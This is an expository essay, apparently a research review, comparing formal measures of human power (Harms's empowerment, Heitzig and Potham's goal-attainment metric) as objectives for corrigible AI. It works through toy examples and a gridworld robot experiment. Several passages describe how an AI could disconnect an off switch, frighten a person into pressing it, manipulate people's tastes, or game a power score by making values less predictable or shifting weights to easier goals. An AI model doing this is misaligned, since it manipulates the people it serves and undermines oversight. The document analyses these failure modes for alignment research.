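If Alice works out the code and orders cake whenever she wants pizza, her local power rises to 57, the same as with perfect servants. The environment x includes the servants' code and whatever Alice knows about it, so P(A | x, v) should reflect whether she has worked it out. This improves on counting bits because it doesn't count control she can't use. However, the score depends on a prediction of how clever she is, so a designer who overestimates her would calculate 57 even if the servants bring her broccoli nearly every night.

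### Averaging over values

Local power still depends on one value function, and if that were the function Alice actually holds, the AI would have to know her tastes to calculate its score. Harms removes the dependence by drawing v from Q as well:

power(x) = average of local power(x, v), over v drawn from Q

The formula now uses two independent draws from Q, v and v′. The draw v determines whose success the formula measures, while v′ determines how the world responds directly to values and supplies the action for comparison.

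With Alice's three dishes, the calculation is short. If three numbers come at random from the range −100 to 100, on average the highest is about 50, the middle one about 0 and the lowest about −50. Someone with perfect servants who orders her favourite 90% of the time can therefore expect

0.9 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × (−50) = 42.5

The second term is zero because the dinner in it depends only on v′, which is independent of v, and Q treats all three dishes alike, so the dinner's average rating under v is 0. Power with perfect servants is therefore about 42.5. With the clumsy servants it is 0.645 × 50 − 0.1775 × 50, or about 23.4.

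The next table compares these scores with how much the real Alice enjoys her dinner. It adds a fifth set of servants, who serve pizza every night whatever she wants or orders.

| Servants | Alice's average rating of her dinner | Her local power | Power averaged over Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 | 23.4 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 56.7 | 42.5 |
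| Read her body language and ignore her orders | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a perverse code that she hasn't worked out | −40.5 | −53.8 | −21.3 |
| Always serve pizza | 80 | 0 | 0 |

When the servants are obedient, Alice's power averaged over Q is lower than her local power because her actual tastes are unusually strong. The gap between her favourite and least favourite dish is 130 points, compared with about 100 for a typical draw from Q. The last column would be the same for a queen who hated pizza, as long as she ordered as accurately.

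### What the choice of Q decides

The second term is zero in some cases but not all. Suppose there are only pizza lovers and cake lovers, and each type values its favourite dish at 100 and the other at −100. Everyone orders their favourite without mistakes, and perfect servants bring it. If Q gives the two types equal weight, the first term is 100 and the second is 0, so power is 100.

If Q instead puts 90% of its weight on pizza lovers, the first term is still 100. But two independent draws from Q now agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the second term is 0.82 × 100 − 0.18 × 100 = 64, and power falls to 36. A person who could get a good dinner by copying a stranger's order gains less from placing her own. Harms subtracted the second term because he wanted a score of zero to match the ordinary idea of being powerless. But the servants do the same thing in both cases, and the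 score fell only because the mix of imagined customers changed.

Outside toy examples, there are usually infinitely many possible value functions, so Harms proposes weighting them by simplicity instead of equally. A value function counts for more if it takes less information to describe. For example, "the more pizza the better" would outweigh "pizza on Tuesdays, unless it has rained". Harms calls this choice somewhat arbitrary, but he firmly requires that Q be fixed beforehand and not depend on the environment. Otherwise, an AI could raise the score by changing which values people are likely to have.

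Weighting values by simplicity conveniently makes the sum finite, but simplicity has no obvious connection with what people want. Most human concerns, such as a particular friendship or a fair trial, need long descriptions, so this weighting gives each of them very little weight. Turner and colleagues' observation that a suitable Q can make an inescapable state look powerful also applies here.

The choice of Domain matters just as much. If the servants bring Alice every meal she orders but lock her in the palace, her power over her diet is still 42.5. A designer could widen the Domain to include her freedom to leave, since Harms allows a Domain to combine several aspects of the world. But the wider the Domain, the more the designer must predict about what she would do under each value function and what would happen as a result.

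Harms also holds x fixed while the values vary, instead of first averaging over the environment. In his example, an AI generates a random number and uses it to choose both what to bring about and what to make the human want. The person's values therefore do not cause the outcome, but someone who knew only those values could work out the number, and from it the outcome, and might conclude that the values had been satisfied. With x fixed, the number is already settled, so imagining that the person wanted something else gives no new information about it.

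### The empowerment of a policy

A power score for one environment doesn't yet evaluate an AI, because an AI can influence which environment comes about. Harms therefore treats its policy as part of the environment, upstream of everything else in it. He defines a policy's *empowerment* as

empowerment(π) = expected power if the AI follows policy π − expected power if it follows the null policy, π₀

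Each expectation is taken over the environments that the corresponding policy makes likely. Harms's measure differs from the information-theoretic empowerment of Klyubin and colleagues because it is expressed in the units of the value functions rather than in bits, and because it is a property of the AI's policy, although the power it measures is the principal's.

Suppose an AI joins Alice's household while the servants are still clumsy. If it does nothing, her power over her diet stays at 23.4. It could train the servants until they always bring what she orders, which would raise her power to 42.5, an empowerment of 19.1. If the training had only an 80% chance of working and otherwise changed nothing, the empowerment would be 0.8 × 19.1, or 15.3. The AI could instead teach the servants to read her body language and ignore her orders. This would reduce her power to 0, an empowerment of −23.4,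 even though she would get pizza every night.

The AI could also help Alice express herself, for example by giving her a clearer menu so that she orders her favourite every time instead of 90% of the time. With the clumsy servants, this raises her power to 27.5, an empowerment of only 4.1. With both trained servants and the clearer menu, her power reaches 50, an empowerment of 26.6. This is more than the two separate gains combined, because an accurate order helps more when the servants carry it out. Harms expected an AI that maximised this quantity to help people put their values into words, as well as to act on what they said.

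The same arithmetic applies to an off switch. Here the Domain is whether an AI keeps running. Q gives equal weight to wanting it on and wanting it off, and each value function assigns 100 to the preferred outcome and −100 to the other. If the person presses the switch exactly when they want the AI off, and the switch works, their power is 100. If the AI disconnects the switch, their power falls to 0 because the outcome no longer depends on their action. If the AI frightens them into pressing the switch whatever they want, their power is also 0, because their action no longer depends on their values.

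Harms treated empowerment as only one part of a measure of corrigibility. He multiplied it by a factor that shrinks the more the AI's policy shifts the principal's actual values. He also tried to extend the definitions from a single decision to a series of decisions.

### From definition to training signal

Five months before the withdrawal, Potham and Harms proposed in their research plan to design a formal metric of this kind for corrigibility, citing Harms's essay. They planned to use it as the reward for AI agents that interact with simulated principals. Successful runs would become examples for fine-tuning language models, and the agents' learned estimates of future reward could supply an extra training signal. The plan included four other training methods, among them sets of example conversations and adversarial testing.

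Harms was more cautious in the 2024 essays, where he wrote that it would be a grave mistake to put such formulas at the centre of training for a highly capable AI. Nobody could calculate them exactly at realistic scale, so a developer would have to train on an approximation. He thought it would probably be better, in that case, to have the AI imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. He trusted people to notice subtle failures in a concrete situation more than he trusted an equation to rule them out.

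Simulated principals solve one of the practical problems. A programmer can specify how often a simulated Alice orders her favourite dish under every value function in Q, so P(A | x, v) is known exactly. For a real Alice, an AI would have to infer this probability from how she behaves under the one set of values she has.

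## Heitzig and Potham's count of the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham supply a formula for the probabilities that Harms left to the modeller. Their 2025 metric predicts how a fallible person would pursue each goal in a long list and scores an AI on how many of those goals the person could reach and how reliably. They call the result "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous power" because it depends not only on what is physically possible but also on what people know and how well they reason.

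### Adding up the chances

A goal in this metric is a set of outcomes, any of which would satisfy the person. "Pizza" can be a goal, and so can "anything except broccoli". For each goal g, V(g) is the probability that the person gets one of those outcomes if they pursue g while the AI follows its policy. A discount factor makes slow success count for a little less. At 0.99 per step, a goal that is certain but ten steps away has a V of about 0.90. The person's power is

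W = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of V(g)^ζ

where ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2.

The listed goals are the sampled values, and the sampling distribution Q gives them equal weight. The AI does not know which goal anyone actually has and forms no beliefs about it. To predict what people will do, it averages over goals drawn uniformly and independently for each person, assuming that goals might change at any time. The list must be wide enough that every possible course of events satisfies at least one goal, because otherwise the sum could be zero, which has no logarithm.

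A person who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so two certain options give 1 bit. The exponent ζ matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the person can only choose which of two fair coins to toss, and each coin leads to two outcomes that the other can't produce. The person can then reach each of the four outcomes with probability 1/2. If ζ were 1, the sum would be 4 × 1/2 = 2, the same as for two certain options. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so W is 0 and the metric ranks two certain options above four uncertain ones.

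The exponent also favors improving the chances of goals that are already more likely to be reached. With lessons on offer, Ana had a 60% chance of playing her piano piece and a 20% chance of holding a conversation in Portuguese. Raising the piano chance by 10 percentage points would add 0.7² − 0.6² = 0.13 to her sum, while the same increase for Portuguese would add 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05. A plain average of attainable utility would count the two improvements equally.

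Randomness that a person can't influence lowers their measured power. If four outcomes are equally likely whatever someone does, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 and W is −2. If one outcome is certain whatever they do, W is 0. The person has no influence in either case, but an AI would raise W by 2 bits by replacing the random outcome with a fixed one. Heitzig and Potham see an advantage in ζ = 2 here, because it makes the range symmetric. With four goals, power runs from −2 bits when chance decides everything to 2 bits when the person does.

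Queen Alice's dinner shows how this count differs from Harms's measure. Suppose there are three goals, one for each dish, and Alice still orders the dish she wants 90% of the time.

| Servants | Harms's power, averaged over Q | Heitzig and Potham's W, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 23.4 | 0.32 |
| Always bring what she orders | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Always serve pizza | 0 | 0 |
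| Pick a dish at random | 0 | −1.58 |

Both measures give obedient servants higher scores. Unlike Harms's measure, W doesn't subtract a baseline, so it also depends on how predictable dinner is when Alice's order makes no difference.

The servants who read Alice's body language are harder to fit into Heitzig and Potham's model. It has no separate variable for values, and a goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so a modeller who includes these servants must count Alice's expression as an action. If her face always shows what she wants, her power is then log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is more than perfect obedience gives her. An AI could therefore score well by reading people while ignoring their orders, whereas Harms's formula would give that AI a score of 0.

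### A person who makes mistakes

To calculate V, the AI needs to predict what a person would do for each goal. Heitzig and Potham's model begins with the person's own estimate of how likely each available action is to achieve the goal. The person then usually picks a good action, but not always. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to

e^(β × estimated chance of success)

a rule known as *softmax*. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one action is sure to succeed and another is sure to fail, a person with β = 3 picks the right one 95% of the time, and a person with β = 0 tosses a coin. The model also gives the person some probability of acting out of habit without deliberating at all.

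People's estimates depend on what they expect others to do. The model treats these expectations as fixed beliefs, which may come from social norms. On a road where most drivers expect the others to keep right, the AI predicts that they will keep right, and it keeps right too to avoid collisions. The beliefs don't have to be true, so an AI can sometimes raise its score by making them less accurate.

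The person in the model also assumes that the AI will respond to each action in whatever way is worst for the person's goal, unless it has made a binding commitment not to. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption because it rewards the AI for making commitments, and they do not claim that people think this way. The assumption affects only the prediction of what the person will do. When the AI calculates V, it uses the policy it will really follow.

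A designer can use this model to compute the probability of each action, even for goals that nobody has been seen to pursue, as long as β is roughly right. Heitzig and Potham suggest a β of about 3 to 7 for people who err between 0.1% and 5% of the time.

### Labelled buttons

Suppose an AI can perform task A or task B, a person wants one of them, and there are two unlabelled buttons. If the AI simply performs A, one goal is certain and the other is impossible, so the sum is 1 and W is 0. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person with β = 3 presses the right one 95% of the time. The sum is then 2 × 0.953² = 1.81, and W is 0.86 bits.

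The AI could also leave the buttons unlabelled but secretly plan to do A for one and B for the other. Since neither button rules out the wrong task, a person who expects the worst sees no difference between them and presses one at random. The sum falls to 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and W is −1. The AI therefore does best by labelling the buttons, even though it doesn't know which task the person wants. The worst-case assumption isn't essential here because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, a person who expected the AI to choose at random couldn't tell the buttons apart either.

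However, the result depends on how competent the AI thinks the person is. Labelling scores higher than acting alone only if 2p² is greater than 1, where p is the chance that the person presses the right button, so p must be above about 71%. If the AI thinks someone would press the right button only 65% of the time, it scores higher by picking a task itself. Most people would still want to be asked, since the AI has only a 50% chance of picking the right task.

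When goals outnumber buttons, as they usually will, the AI would divide the goals into groups and label each button with the policy that serves one group best. Heitzig and Potham suggest approximating this with a form of *k-means clustering*, which alternates between finding the best policy for each group and moving each goal to the group whose policy serves it best.

### How many options to offer

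Because people make mistakes, adding options can reduce their power. Suppose the AI offers k options, each of which achieves a different goal. The person picks the one they want with probability

V = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

so the sum is k × V^ζ. It is largest when

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19. The table compares W with information-theoretic empowerment, which keeps rising because it doesn't account for mistakes.

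| Options offered | Chance of picking the one they want | W, in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Heitzig and Potham describe this as offering many options without overwhelming people. But with 19 options, the person picks the wrong one almost half the time. At the best menu size, the chance of success is always close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is 1/2 when ζ is 2. A designer who wanted people to succeed more often could increase ζ. With ζ = 3, the AI would offer nine or ten options, and the person would choose correctly about 70% of the time.

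The formula's optimal menu size is also very sensitive to β. At β = 7, the upper end of the range that Heitzig and Potham suggest, it is almost 1,100 options. In the model, each extra wrong option is another equally likely mistake, whereas people can skip whole sections of a real menu. The general point that adding options eventually stops helping is more convincing than any particular number.

### Asking for confirmation

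The same model predicts that an AI will sometimes check an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person who wants A or B makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. If the AI obeys at once, 10% of orders lead to the wrong task. If it requires one confirmation, the person gets the wrong task only by choosing wrongly twice, which happens 1% of the time. The order and the confirmation agree on the right task 81% of the time. In the remaining 18% of cases they disagree and the exchange starts again, which takes more time.

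With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the 2025 paper concluded that the AI would ask back twice. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised this to once, because the earlier formula had discounted the failed rounds but not the time taken by the final, successful one. When both are discounted, V is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks back once and 0.958 if it asks twice. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't allow for mistakes.

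More mistakes don't always lead to more questions. As the error rate rises, people also more often fail to confirm correct orders, and at some point further checking does more harm than good.

These figures assume that the AI cares only about the person's present power. If it also values their later power, it asks more often, because the person keeps the choice until the AI acts. Some delay is sensible before an irreversible action, such as deleting an archive. But the AI would gain from delaying even if the person had already made up their mind. It does obey eventually, since a choice that never takes effect would not count as power.

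### More than one person

An assistant that empowers only its user can take power away from a bystander, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* found. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's power into a single reward. Let X be a person's sum before taking the logarithm, so that someone with two certain options has X = 2. At each moment, the AI's reward is

−(sum, over all people, of 1/X^ξ)^η

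where ξ (xi) is 1 and η (eta) is 1.1. A larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful, and an η above 1 makes the AI prefer power that stays fairly steady over time.

With ξ = 1, each person adds 1/X to a total that the AI tries to keep small. Someone with only one option adds 1, someone with two adds 1/2, and someone with a thousand adds 0.001. If an AI serves two people with two options each, the total starts at 1. If the AI then reduces one person to a single option, that person's share alone is 1. The other person's share is always above 0, so the total rises however many options they gain.

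This protection weakens once there is a third person. Three people with two options each give a total of 1.5. If one loses the choice and the other two rise to eight options each, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the AI's score improves. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that if k other people start with one binary choice each, no gains to them can outweigh the loss of one person's last binary choice, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For ξ = 1, that limit is one other person. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. A person with two options would then count for about a millionth as much as a person with only one, so the AI's decisions would depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

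Trade-offs are easier among people with many options. Taking one option from a person who has 100 lowers the AI's score by about as much as giving one or two to another person with 100, or four or five to a person with 200, would raise it.

The preference for equality also depends on how resources turn into power. If each extra pound adds the same number of bits, the AI splits money evenly between two people. But suppose a person's power in bits is the square of their share of the money. An even split gives each person a quarter of a bit and a total of 1.68, while giving everything to one person gives a total of 1.5. The AI prefers the lower total, so it would give all the money to one person. This could happen when half the money is nearly useless, as half a deposit is to someone trying to buy a house.

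The reward has no term for the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls part of the world. In every box, fewer than half of the switches have readable labels. The AI gives people the switches they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would delay opening the next box. People gain power at every step, but the AI ends up with more switches than they do. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem when human power is also rising.

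### A robot, a key and a locked door

To test the objective, Heitzig and Potham simulated one robot and one human in a small grid world. The human wanted to reach a particular square, but a locked door blocked the way and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know which square, and its list of the human's possible goals included every open square.

The robot learned by *tabular Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation and updates it by trial and error. In the first phase of training, the program learned how a human with each possible goal would behave. To speed up learning, it received extra rewards for moving closer to the goal. In the second phase, it held that behaviour fixed and trained the robot on the resulting power score.

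The robot chose actions at random but favoured better ones. An action that halved the expected future penalty was 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the alternative. Heitzig and Potham prefer this *soft maximisation* because their metric probably misses some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximised it could drive those aspects to very bad levels.

Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times with different random seeds. In all five runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so that the human could pass. It received no separate reward for any of these steps. Moving out of the way is the most interesting step, because if the robot had stayed in the doorway, unlocking the door would not have given the human access to anything.

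The result shows that the equations can produce a useful sequence of actions without any guess about the human's goal, and that a simple learning algorithm can find that sequence. But five successes out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The simulated human followed the model that the robot used to predict them, so the test could not show what happens when that model is wrong. There was only one human, so the test did not cover the rule for combining people's power. The human also could not give the robot orders, and the robot could not influence what the human believed or wanted.

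The task was easy for any measure of this type. Opening the door gives access to more squares and takes none away, so an assistant scored on information-theoretic empowerment would probably have opened it too. A harder test would include a choice on which the measures disagree, such as whether to offer 19 options or 100.

### The 2026 revision

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham examine why the formula should have this form. They list conditions that a measure of power should meet and prove which formulas satisfy them. One condition is that power over independent choices should add up. If someone can choose any of three dinners and any of four songs, they have 12 combinations, and their power over both should equal their power over dinner plus their power over music. A logarithm has this property, since log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4. Another condition is that delaying every goal equally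 must not change which of two situations gives a person more power. Together with the other conditions, this leads to the term V^ζ. The paper contains no new experiment, and they leave large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper.

ζ must be greater than 1 because of a condition that openly favours reliability, under which moving some chance of success from a harder goal to an easier one increases power. Anyone who would rather see Ana's Portuguese improve than her piano playing can reject that condition, and the proof then no longer supports ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham also concede that they chose the formula for V partly because it was the simplest available.

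The revision removes the worst-case assumption, and designers now supply the model of human behaviour. Commitments are still worthwhile under a milder condition. If a perfectly rational person thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out, the AI does at least as well by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway.

Making the human model an input gives designers more freedom, but the score is only as accurate as that model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, which they call "wishful thinking". For example, an AI that overestimates β will calculate that people have more power than they do and offer them menus that are too long. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to search for such failures.

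They also acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result. If designers list a hundred goals about the colour of a wall and one about staying healthy, wall colours get a hundred times the weight of health. An appendix suggests making every possible state of the world a goal instead. But then the same problem arises in the world model, where extra shades of paint become extra states. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had advised against using single states as goals, partly because such a set would behave badly when somebody refined the model. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) continues the work on how this kind of metric relates to the older measure.

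The appendix also describes a more modest use for the score. An AI could help its principal with whatever they ask for, but take only actions it doesn't expect to reduce total human power in the long run. This resembles non-obstruction, except that the constraint applies to total power rather than to each goal.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could start without knowing people's goals, learn about them from behaviour, and give more weight to the goals it comes to think are likely. It would then spend less effort on making marathons achievable for people who never run. But the weights would depend on what people actually want, so the sampling distribution would no longer be fixed in advance.

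## Why changing a person's values earns the AI nothing

A fixed sampling distribution Q is only one of four assumptions behind the claim that a power score removes the incentive to change people's values:

1. The designers fix Q before the AI acts, and nothing the AI does can alter it.
2. A person's values are separate from everything else that shapes what they do, such as beliefs, skills and habits.
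3. The AI's influence changes only how likely the person is to hold each set of values. It doesn't change what they would do if they held a given set, or what would happen as a result.
4. The AI chooses between policies only by their scores.

If all four hold, two policies that differ only in the values they produce earn the same score, so the AI has no reason to prefer either.

The second and third assumptions are hard to satisfy, because a conversation that changes what people want usually also changes what they believe or how they act. The fourth is easier to overlook. Du and colleagues' assistant was rewarded for the human's empowerment and also received a general task reward. If such a task reward included user ratings, changing what users like could again raise the AI's score, this time through the ratings. Training can also leave an AI with habits that no part of its score encourages.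 *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models trained on internet text seem to learn manipulative behaviour by imitation, so we can't identify all their incentives from their objective alone.

### Where the actual values drop out

Harms's formula subtracts the average of v(d′) from the average of v(d), and it draws both v and v′ from Q.

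The environment x therefore affects power only through P(A | x, v), what the person would do under each set of values, and P(D | x, v, a), what would happen if they did it. The formula for power doesn't include P(V | x), the probability that the person actually holds a set of values. If two environments differ only in P(V | x), the person has the same power in both. Subtracting the expected power under the null policy doesn't change this, because it takes the same number away from each.

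Suppose Queen Alice starts out with little interest in food. She rates broccoli at 30, cake at 10 and pizza at 0. As before, she orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other two dishes 5% of the time, and her servants always bring what she orders. An AI spends the summer praising pizza, and by autumn she rates pizza at 100, cake at 10 and broccoli at 0.

| Score | Before the summer | After the summer |
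|---|---|---|
| Alice's average rating of her dinner | 27.5 | 90.5 |
| Her local power, using the values she holds | 14.2 | 53.8 |
| Her power averaged over Q | 42.5 | 42.5 |

An AI scored on Alice's satisfaction gains 63 points. Local power calculated from her actual values also rises, because her order matters more to her when her tastes are stronger. Power averaged over Q stays at 42.5 because, under any taste, Alice would still order her favourite dish 90% of the time and still receive it. Her power would have fallen if the praise had also left her ordering pizza by reflex on nights when she wanted broccoli.

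Carroll and colleagues describe a general test for such incentives. They draw diagrams with arrows running from an AI's decisions, through the world, to the quantity it is trained to increase. The AI has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its decisions to that quantity. A recommender system rewarded for engagement has an incentive to influence its users, because the posts it selects change their state of mind, which affects its later rewards. With a power score, a path runs from the AI's praise to Alice's taste and then to her dinner, but it doesn't reach the score, because the score depends on sampled tastes rather than her actual taste.

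Carroll and colleagues also distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. Designers can hide an incentive by having a system plan with an inaccurate model in which its outputs don't affect some part of the user's state. A power score doesn't require an inaccurate model. The AI can predict exactly how its praise will affect Alice and still have nothing to gain from that effect.

The designers also don't have to decide how Alice's values should have developed. Some other methods compare a person with their initial state, or with the "natural shifts" that would have occurred without the AI. The initial state is a poor standard because people often change for good reasons, such as reading the news, and natural shifts are hard to estimate. A power score avoids both problems. It doesn't reward the AI for changing a person's values, but it doesn't penalize the AI for doing so either.

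Byrnes considers a similar indifference in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He imagines an AI that gives people information without aiming at what they end up wanting. He thinks this fits ordinary ideas about manipulation well. But he rejects it because an AI has to care whether people understand in order to explain something new and unintuitive to them, and what they believe affects what they want.

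A power score partly answers Byrnes's objection, because the AI is indifferent to Alice's values but not to all her beliefs. If the menu is in a language she can't read, translating it makes her orders more accurate whatever her tastes are, which raises her power. The AI therefore has a reason to make sure she understands the menu, but no reason to want her to like pizza. Byrnes's point that beliefs and wants are entangled is still a reason to doubt the second assumption.

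### If Q followed the person

Making Q match the values that Alice probably holds, rather than filling it with tastes she will never have, would cause a problem. Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible value functions. One gives pizza 1 and cake 0, and the other does the reverse. Alice is a pizza lover with probability p and a cake lover with probability 1 − p, and Q uses the same probabilities. She always orders her favourite and gets it.

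The first term of her power is 1, since an order that matches v always brings the dish that v rates highest. The second term is the chance that two independent draws from Q agree, which is p² + (1 − p)². Her power is therefore

power = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

| Probability that Alice loves pizza | Power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 |

If Alice almost certainly loves pizza, the AI can raise its score by making her tastes less predictable. It might alternate praise of pizza with praise of cake until nobody can guess which she will want. Moving p from 0.9 to 0.5 would nearly triple her measured power, although her servants would obey her no better than before. If she is equally likely to prefer any of n dishes, her power is 1 − 1/n, so the AI gains each time it adds a dish she might crave. Harms noticed this problem and said it would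 be a really bad idea to design an AI to make people's values more random.

The bottom row is an example of a limiting case he also describes. If Q puts all its weight on one value function, v and v′ are always the same, so the two terms are equal and power is zero however well the servants obey. By this measure, a person with completely settled convictions would have no power. He calls such a Q a fatalistic way of looking at Alice, because it no longer treats her choices as caused by her values.

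The incentive reverses if the servants bring cake when Alice orders pizza and pizza when she orders cake. If she hasn't noticed, her power is −2p(1 − p). The AI could raise this from −0.5 to 0 by making her certain to love pizza, without correcting the servants. Whether the AI gains by making her tastes less or more predictable depends on whether the servants follow her orders.

A score without the subtracted term has a more familiar problem. Heitzig and Potham consider replacing their equal count of goals with a weighted one,

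X = sum, over all goals g, of w(g) × V(g)²

in which more plausible goals have larger weights w. Suppose the weights are the AI's current estimates of what Ana wants for the wedding. With lessons, she has a 60% chance of playing the piano piece, and she is certain to get a recording if she wants one. If the AI is 90% sure that she wants to play, X is 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.42. If it persuades her to want a recording, and the weights switch, X rises to 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.94. Ana can't achieve anything she couldn't achieve before. The AI has simply moved the weight to an easier goal, as it did when its score was her satisfaction.

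Q can change with people's values even if nobody intends it to. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of possible goals from the way language models represent human goals. This would mostly require statistics about people in general, and no data about any one person. The list stays fixed if designers derive it once and store it, but if they derive it again every year from new text, an AI with millions of users could gradually change the list by influencing that text. A diagram in the 2026 paper includes the possible goals in the AI's world model and shows that the AI's actions affect the world, which in turn affects the models behind its score. Designers would need to keep the goals fixed while they corrected the rest of the world model.

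### Which values to sample

Any fixed Q makes the AI indifferent to a person's actual values, provided the other assumptions hold. This is true even if Q contains only trivial values, such as opinions about wallpaper. The choice of Q still matters because it determines what the AI does instead of trying to change the person's values.

Equal weights are the simplest choice when the set of possible values is finite, even if it is large. With three dishes and whole-number ratings from −100 to 100, there are 201³, or about 8 million, value functions, and with ten dishes there are about 10²³. For a set that large, an AI would have to estimate the average from a random sample. In the 2026 paper, equal weights follow from a "neutrality" condition, under which a person's power depends on how many goals they can attain, and how reliably, but not on which goals.

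Equal weights don't work for an infinite set, and Harms weights value functions by simplicity instead. One common method halves the weight for every extra bit in the shortest description, so a value function that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. However, Harms writes that the weight should be inversely proportional to complexity. Taken literally, this would give the 20-bit function half the weight of the 10-bit one, but weights that shrink so slowly add up to infinity if there are value functions of every length. Simplicity also depends on the language used for the description. Under the halving method, switching to a language that needs 10 more bits for one value function, and no more for another, changes their relative weight about a thousandfold.

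A third option is a *partition*, a list of goals in which every possible outcome satisfies exactly one. No outcome counts twice, but the score depends on how finely the designers divide the outcomes. Suppose Alice can have broccoli, cake or pizza for certain, and each dish is one goal. Heitzig and Potham's sum is 3, and her power is 1.58 bits. Now suppose the designers split pizza into "pizza with olives" and "pizza without olives", while the cook adds olives at random half the time. Alice has a 50% chance of getting whichever of these she wants, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and her power drops to 1.32 bits even though her dinners are the same. If the designers distinguished 100 equally likely arrangements of toppings, pizza would add only 0.01 to the sum. This is especially a problem if the AI builds its own world model and the goals are sets of states in that model. A change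 to the model can then change the list of goals, even if nobody meant to change what Q covers.

Changing the weights on goals sometimes doesn't change what the AI does. In a supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham imagine a world with many independent features. A coin toss sets each feature unless someone pays one unit of money to choose the setting. Each goal specifies some number of features, k. An AI that has to divide a sum of money between two people splits it evenly if all goals have equal weight. It still does so if each goal's weight is 1/k, which favours vague goals, or 2ᵏ, which strongly favours specific ones.

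But those two people have the same goals and pay the same prices, so the weights affect both alike. The weights matter more when the AI has to choose between goals. Suppose it has time either to raise Ana's chance of playing the piano piece by 60 percentage points or to raise her chance of holding a conversation in Portuguese by 50. With equal weights it teaches her the piano, but if Portuguese has one and a half times the weight, it teaches her Portuguese instead.

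### Putting values on one scale

Averaging across value functions also requires a common scale. In decision theory, multiplying all of a person's ratings of outcomes by the same positive number doesn't change their choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether one person's tastes are stronger than another's. Harms therefore keeps every value function between the same two limits.

The limits leave some freedom, which can change what the AI does. Suppose the palace kitchen can add either sushi or curry, and Q contains three equally weighted value functions. Two rate sushi at 3 and curry at 1. The third rates sushi at −50 and curry at 50.

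| Scale | Average for sushi | Average for curry |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | −14.7 | 17.3 |
| Each value function stretched to run from −100 to 100 | 33.3 | −33.3 |

The AI adds curry in the first case and sushi in the second. Harms reasonably chooses not to stretch the ratings, but somebody still has to decide what a rating of 100 means for a value function that nobody holds.

Heitzig and Potham avoid the question by using probabilities of success, which already run from 0 to 1. They point out that this also rules out "utility monsters", whose enormous ratings would otherwise dominate the total. But a goal can't express how much somebody wants something. If the three value functions become goals, sushi satisfies two and curry satisfies one, however much the curry lover wants curry.

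A designer could bring back degrees of preference by listing overlapping goals. If the list contains both "pizza" and "pizza or cake", pizza satisfies two goals, cake one and broccoli none. But the number of overlapping goals then determines how strongly the score favours pizza, so the designer still makes the same partly arbitrary choice when writing the list.

### What someone would do with other values

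Both formulas require the probability of each action under values the person doesn't hold. This is easy to imagine for Alice's dinner, since a queen who loved broccoli would usually order broccoli. It is harder for Ana's marathon, because the probability depends on how long she has wanted to run one. If she had wanted to since childhood, she would probably have trained for years and have friends who run, and her chance of finishing might be 80%. If she had acquired the wish this morning, she would have neither the training nor the friends, and her chance might be 20%.

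Harms's formula requires the 20%, because x includes Ana's history and stays fixed while her values vary. His extension to a series of decisions makes this explicit by giving each moment its own values and treating all earlier values and actions as part of its environment. Calculating Ana's power in June therefore means replacing her June values but keeping her January values and everything they led her to do.

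A person's actual values still affect the score through the skills she has developed. Someone who has loved the piano for years will appear to have more power over music than over running. Changing her values in January could change her June score by changing what she learns in between, so the AI's indifference is exact only for a single decision.

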